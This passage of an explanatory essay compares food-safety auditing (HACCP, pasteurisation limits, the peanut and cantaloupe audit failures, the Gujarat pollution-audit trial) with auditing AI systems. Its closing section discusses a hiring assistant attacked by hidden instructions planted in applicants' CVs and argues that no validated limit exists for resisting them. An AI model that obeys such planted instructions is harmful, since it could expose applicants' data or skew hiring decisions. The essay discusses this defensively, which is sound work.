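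Each company still writes its own plan. General Mills has a separate one for each of the three North American plants that make Honey Nut Cheerios. A manager at the turkey producer Butterball told NASA that companies no longer wait for the government to tell them what to do, but have to "justify why we're doing it". A hiring vendor that chooses its own pass mark for fairness has similar freedom, but a food company can often justify its choice with laboratory evidence.

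### How a dairy controls one hazard

*Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, can get into milk from infected cows, sheep and goats. Wittwer, Hammer and colleagues explain in *Inactivation Kinetics of Coxiella burnetii During High-Temperature Short-Time Pasteurization of Milk* (2022) that most legal rules on pasteurisation follow the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards that governments agree on. The Codex treats this bacterium as the most heat-resistant microbe in milk that doesn't form spores, so heating that kills enough of it should also kill enough of the others. A common treatment is 72 °C for 15 seconds.

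HACCP now has seven principles, and a dairy might apply them like this:

| Principle | At the dairy |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Raw milk may contain *C. burnetii* and other harmful microbes |
| Find the critical control points | The heating step, because no later step kills them |
| Set critical limits | At least 72 °C for at least 15 seconds |
| Monitor | A sensor records the temperature of the hot milk, while the pump speed and the length of the pipe fix the time |
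| Correct | A valve sends milk that is too cool back for reheating |
| Verify | Staff test the valve and compare the sensor with a reference thermometer |
| Keep records | The dairy stores the temperature charts for inspectors |

The limit works because heat kills bacteria at a predictable rate. At a given temperature, the same percentage dies in each interval however many there were at the start, as the University of Guelph's *Dairy Processing* explains. The number of survivors, N, is therefore

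N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t is the heating time and D is the time that kills 90 per cent. According to *Detection of Coxiella burnetii in Bulk Tank Milk of Dairy Small Ruminant Farms in Greece*, pasteurisation has to reduce *C. burnetii* by at least five factors of ten. Fifteen seconds will do this if D is 3 seconds or less. A carton that started with 100,000 bacteria would then contain one on average.

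A small drop in temperature lets many more bacteria survive. An older treatment heats milk to 63 °C for 30 minutes. If that is as lethal as 72 °C for 15 seconds, bacteria die 120 times as fast at the higher temperature, or about ten times as fast for every 4.3 degrees. On these figures, milk that reached only 70 °C for 15 seconds would keep about 1.9 per cent of its bacteria instead of 0.001 per cent. A dairy therefore needs a continuous temperature record and an automatic valve, and an annual visit would be a poor substitute.

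Food scientists call the evidence behind such a limit validation. It shows that the plan will control the hazard if staff carry it out properly. Temperature is a proxy for safety, but heat is known to kill the microbe. A dairy has to heat the milk to meet the limit, unless it falsifies the charts.

Scientists still have to check the limit when a new microbe appears. In late 2023 the H5N1 bird flu virus began spreading among American dairy cattle. *Pasteurisation temperatures effectively inactivate influenza A viruses in milk* reports that several flu viruses became undetectable in less than 15 seconds at 72 °C, and that comparable heating inactivated H5N1. *The Thermal Stability of Influenza Viruses in Milk*, however, describes one experiment in which heated samples showed no virus in cell cultures but still infected chicken eggs, and another in which a little virus survived when the starting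 amount was very high. The formula predicts the second result, because it fixes the proportion of virus that survives, not the number. *Repeated oral exposure to H5N1 influenza virus in pasteurized milk* adds that laboratory heating doesn't fully reproduce heating in a dairy.

Data on some older hazards are thin. *The efficacy and safety of high-pressure processing of food* found that the figures for *Brucella*, another bacterium in raw milk, came only from old studies whose methods did not represent commercial heating. Even a good limit can't protect milk that isn't treated. EHEDG's *GL 1 Continuous Pasteurization of Liquid Food*, a guide to designing and running the equipment, warns that faults in design, operation or maintenance can let unpasteurised or recontaminated milk reach customers.

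Still, from 1993 to 2006, unpasteurised dairy products in the United States caused almost 150 times as many outbreaks per unit sold as pasteurised ones. Farms that sell raw milk may differ from other farms, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

### Illness after the 1996 meat and poultry rule

The evidence that HACCP made meat and poultry safer is weaker. According to NASA's article, known *Salmonella* outbreaks in the United States generally became more numerous between the early to mid-1990s and the early 2000s, while the number of confirmed cases in those outbreaks fell. Jenny Scott, an FDA adviser, told NASA that HACCP's effect was hard to quantify because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had become better at detecting outbreaks.

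Better detection could explain the rise in outbreaks. It could also explain part of the fall in cases, since officials who spot an outbreak sooner can recall the food before more people eat it. *Salmonella* also spreads through eggs, fruit and vegetables, which the 1996 rule did not cover. The rule introduced limits on *Salmonella* in meat and poultry alongside HACCP, so national figures can't show which of the two helped.

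A poultry-industry witness quoted by The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, said regulators had found that nearly all broiler plants met the *Salmonella* standards. Testing the product for bacteria is a better measure of safety than checking for a completed HACCP plan, but the witness had an interest in the result, and the standards allowed some contaminated birds.

HACCP probably reduced illness from meat and poultry. But a plant that sells raw chicken has no equivalent of pasteurisation. Chilling slows bacterial growth and antimicrobial sprays remove some of the bacteria, so a plant can meet its limits and still ship chicken that makes people ill if they undercook it.

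### Two "superior" ratings

Private audits of suppliers cover much more than a critical limit. Customers required the audits of Peanut Corporation of America and Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower; American law did not. CorpWatch's *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, a repost of a New York Times investigation, describes the peanut company's audit by the American Institute of Baking (AIB). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes the farm's audit by a subcontractor of Primus Labs. The illness figures below come from CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) and *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012).

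| | Peanut Corporation, March 2008 | Jensen Farms, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the audit | Kellogg and other food companies | Large retailers |
| Who wrote the criteria | AIB | Primus Labs, using federal regulations and baseline industry standards |
| Who hired the auditor | The peanut company | The farm, from a retailer's list of about ten firms |
| Time on site | Less than a day | About four hours |
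| What the auditor looked at | Documents, food-safety programmes, equipment and buildings | The packing plant, its hygiene, pest control and records |
| What the audit left out | The plant's *Salmonella* test results | Any deduction for washing melons without a disinfectant |
| Result | "Superior" | 96%, "superior" |
| Outbreak | 714 reported illnesses; infection may have contributed to nine deaths | 147 illnesses, 33 deaths |

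At the peanut plant, the auditor confirmed that the company had a programme to detect contamination but didn't ask for the results. The FDA (2009) inspection record lists a positive *Salmonella* test on peanut paste made on 25 January 2008, two months before the audit. The auditor specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to *Salmonella*. He reportedly asked for more than the one day he was given, and the company agreed to pay for extra time only in future audits.

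Customers might have noticed the problem in an earlier audit. Congressman Henry Waxman told food executives that the audit had shown no critical control points at the Georgia plant, which meant the company had no plan to kill *Salmonella*, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009).

Who paid for the audits seems to have affected their findings. Nestlé sent its own auditors to PCA's Georgia plant in 2002 and found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for microbes. It found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier. Stupak told a congressional hearing that the conclusions were "completely different when the auditors were not paid by PCA" (*Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*).

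Even an independent auditor can be deceived by a company that hides its test results. The insurer AIG reportedly paid another firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, to audit the Georgia plant in 2008. That firm found 21 problems but still gave the plant 91 out of 100. It asked for the plant's microbial test results but did not get the positive ones, according to the trade publication Supermarket News. The FDA got them only by invoking a law against bioterrorism. State inspectors had also found only minor problems.

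The cantaloupe auditor had no such excuse, because the front page of the report stated that the farm added no antimicrobial to its wash water. The year before, the farm had used chlorine and scored 95 per cent. It then dropped the chlorine and installed second-hand potato-processing equipment that was hard to clean, yet it scored 96 per cent. The FDA considered both changes probable causes of the contamination.

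The farm's owners said they had replaced the old equipment partly on the advice of the 2010 auditor, who had called it a possible "hotspot". The auditor told the committee's staff that he didn't remember whether he had given any advice. If the owners are right, they were trying to make the farm safer. The change made it less safe, but neither they nor the next auditor had a validated limit they could have used to detect this.

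### What auditors said in their defence

Jerry Walzel, who ran the subcontractor, told the committee that its auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, only draft guidance, and "guidelines are opinions". The president of Primus Labs said his company would be a "rogue element" if it held clients to higher standards than the rest of the industry. This makes some sense, since clients could fairly complain if each auditor scored them by personal opinion. But "superior" was then a very misleading word for meeting the minimum.

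AIB said its auditor was highly qualified and had done nothing wrong, and that the audit covered the peanut plant "at a single point in time". It also stressed that its inspections were educational. AIB sold training as well as audits, and the auditor had himself asked the plant for its business. AIB's president saw no ethical problem because auditors earned a salary and no commission.

The Safe Quality Food Institute, an arm of the American supermarkets' trade association, agreed that traditional audits were inadequate and promoted its own standard as more thorough. It asked for up to a year of records and for evidence of microbial testing. But suppliers still paid their auditors and knew when the audits would take place. The institute didn't require auditors to take samples, reasoning that one or two samples from a single day would be unreliable. The arithmetic of the astronaut meals supports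 this reasoning, but if a few samples are unreliable, access to the company's complete test results is essential.

Primus Labs passed 98.7 per cent of the plants it audited in 2010. At that rate, 13 of every 1,000 plants would fail. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, 87 of the 987 that passed would be dangerous even if all 13 failures were correct. Buying only from plants that passed would then cut a buyer's risk of choosing a dangerous one only from 10 to 8.8 per cent. The farm's distributor couldn't recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

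The high pass rate also limits what the outbreaks show about private audits. When nearly every plant passes, almost any plant that causes an outbreak will have passed its last audit. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) mentions a third case, an egg producer that had high ratings before an outbreak in 2010. Nobody counts the outbreaks that audits prevented, so these cases don't show that private audits are useless on average.

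### A randomised trial of auditors' incentives

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 such plants to a new system for two years.

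| | Old system, 240 plants | New system, 233 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% without notice |
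| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned more |
| Readings that auditors reported within the limit | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the limit when others re-measured | About 56% | About 62% |

The last two rows cover the end of the second year, when the researchers also ordered repeat measurements at plants under the old system. They show that the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

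Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just below the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, where a reading would attract little attention. In the repeat measurements, only 19 per cent were just below the limit and 59 per cent were above it. Auditors usually charged less than proper sampling cost, so some had probably not taken any samples.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement in reporting can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the new system. Plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

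Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. For example, an auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Even if someone did repeat them, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient. The reform didn't end false reporting. About 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year.

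The plants had good reason to care about an honest report, because around one in ten had its water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment. Where a regulator rarely acts, audits might become more accurate without changing anything else. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The reform would probably have helped at the peanut plant, where the company paid for less than a day of the auditor's time. It would have done little at Jensen Farms, where the auditor accurately reported the missing disinfectant but the scoring rules gave it no weight. A second auditor using the same rules would have given roughly the same score.

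The trial is most relevant to AI audits that measure something. New York City could assign auditors to employers at random, pay the auditors from a common fund and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the selection rates from the original data. The Illinois audits of AI developers would be harder to check this way, because a second auditor would often give another opinion on the same documents. Developers there will also still hire their own auditors.

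### Reforms since 2011

The 2011 food-safety law changed companies' duties more than it changed how private auditors work. An FDA official described its requirements for hazard analysis and preventive controls as "HACCP on steroids". Importers must check that their foreign suppliers meet these requirements. In 2015 the FDA also issued binding rules on growing and packing produce, which made it harder for auditors to use the excuse that they had only guidance to go by.

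The law required the FDA to set up a system for accrediting private auditors of imported food and to write model standards for their audits. The FDA did not regulate auditors of domestic food, and the accreditation system did not cover them, although industry observers expected the new standards to influence their work. American suppliers could still choose and pay their auditors.

Buyers made some changes without waiting for the law. After the cantaloupe outbreak, many large retailers began testing melons for *Listeria* and *Salmonella*, and Primus Labs said buyers would require auditors to swab surfaces in the plants they visited. Swabbing can miss bacteria, but it tests for the hazard directly. FDA investigators had found *Listeria* in 13 of the 39 samples they took at Jensen Farms, so a few swabs in July might well have detected it if it was already there.

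### Which AI requirements could have a critical limit

Suppose the hiring vendor adds an assistant that answers applicants' questions and must not reveal one applicant's file to another. This requirement could have a validated limit today. The critical control point is when the software fetches files to answer a question, and the limit is zero files about anyone but the applicant asking. Ordinary access controls can enforce this limit, a log can record every file the software opens, and the vendor can end the session if the log shows a breach.

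The model can't repeat information it never received, whatever the applicant types. The vendor also has to keep applicants' files out of the model's training data and its memory of earlier conversations, much as a dairy has to keep raw milk out of the pipes that carry pasteurised milk.

No such limit exists for resistance to hidden instructions in CVs. The vendor could decide that no more than one test attack in 1,000 may succeed and measure that rate precisely, but no known mechanism connects the attacks in the test with the next one an applicant invents. Scientists could test a new flu virus against the old pasteurisation limit because the virus, unlike an applicant, can't change its behaviour in response to the limit.
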